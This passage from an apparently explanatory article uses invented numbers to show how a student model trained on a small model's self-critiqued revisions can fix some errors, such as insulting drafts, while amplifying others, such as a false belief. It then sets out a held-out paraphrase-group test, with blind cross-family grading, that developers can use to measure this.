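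Zhang suggests having a more advanced model clean up a small model's revisions before training. The revisions would then contain knowledge the small model lacks, but they would no longer be entirely its own work.

### Removing insults and correcting a false belief

Two invented cases show how much depends on the kind of error. All the numbers are assumptions.

In the insult case, a model insults the user in 40% of its drafts. On 95% of prompts, the critique usually catches the insult, and 8% of revisions still contain one. On the other 5%, the insult is disguised as a compliment, and the critique always misses it. The share of revisions with an insult is

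0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 100% = 12.6%

A student that imitates the revisions exactly and samples its answers also insults the user 12.6% of the time, far less often than the drafts do. Sharpening helps further if the insults vary in wording at least as much as the polite answers. Squaring the probabilities of "insult" and "no insult" and rescaling them lowers the rate on the ordinary prompts from 8% to 0.75%, and the overall rate to 5.7%. The sharpened student outperforms the revisions it learned from, although it still gives the disguised insults. This case is favourable because the model can recognise most insults and only has to delete them.

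In the belief case, the model has learned the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. When asked about this in various wordings, it repeats the claim in 95% of its drafts and 85% of its revisions. A student that imitates the revisions is wrong 85% of the time, slightly less often than the drafts. With the same sharpening, it is wrong 97% of the time, more often than the drafts. Neighbouring wordings don't help either. If all the correct revisions came from one unusual wording, a student that answered consistently across wordings would follow the majority and get that one wrong too.

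Asking the model again would often fail to reveal its mistake. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined trivia questions that DeepSeek and Sonnet had answered wrongly. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, three further answers all supported the mistake, though their wording varied.

### A check that developers could run

A developer can test a student against its revisions on prompts kept out of training:

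1. **Build paraphrase groups.** Write about ten wordings of each prompt. Faghih and colleagues discarded near-copies, had a model check that the meaning was the same, and had people check a sample. Add some pairs of similar prompts that need opposite answers.
2. **Collect answers.** For each wording, sample several drafts, several revisions from the full procedure and several student answers, with the same decoding settings for all three.
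3. **Grade them blind.** Use a grader from another model family that does not know where an answer came from, and have people grade a sample.
4. **Compare errors by group.** Calculate the three overall error rates, then compare the student's error rate with that of the revisions within each paraphrase group.

Using a model from a different family reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, so a panel of model graders cannot replace human grades.

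The comparison by group shows what kind of improvement the student has made. The next table gives assumed error rates for three possible students. The first copies the revisions, the second sharpens them by squaring the probabilities of right and wrong, and the third sharpens them and also corrects some of the systematic errors.

| Paraphrase groups | Share of groups | Revisions | Copying student | Sharpening student | Correcting student |
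|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions rarely wrong | 70% | 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Revisions sometimes wrong | 20% | 30% | 30% | 16% | 10% |
| Revisions usually wrong | 10% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 40% |
| All groups | 100% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 13% | 6.7% |

The sharpening student does better than the revisions overall, but worse on groups of examples where the revisions are usually wrong. An average alone would not show this, and those groups may include the most serious errors.

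The developer should use one batch of revisions to sort the groups and a fresh batch to measure their error rates. Otherwise, some groups will look bad only because their first revisions happened to contain more errors than usual, and the student will appear to have corrected errors that were never systematic. The test also needs many separate groups, because results from different wordings of one question are not independent. With one student answer and one revision per group, 500 groups and error rates near 15%, the difference between the student's and the revisions' error rates has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points if their errors are independent. With 2,000 groups, it is about 2.2 points. The margin is smaller if the student and the revisions tend to fail on the same prompts.
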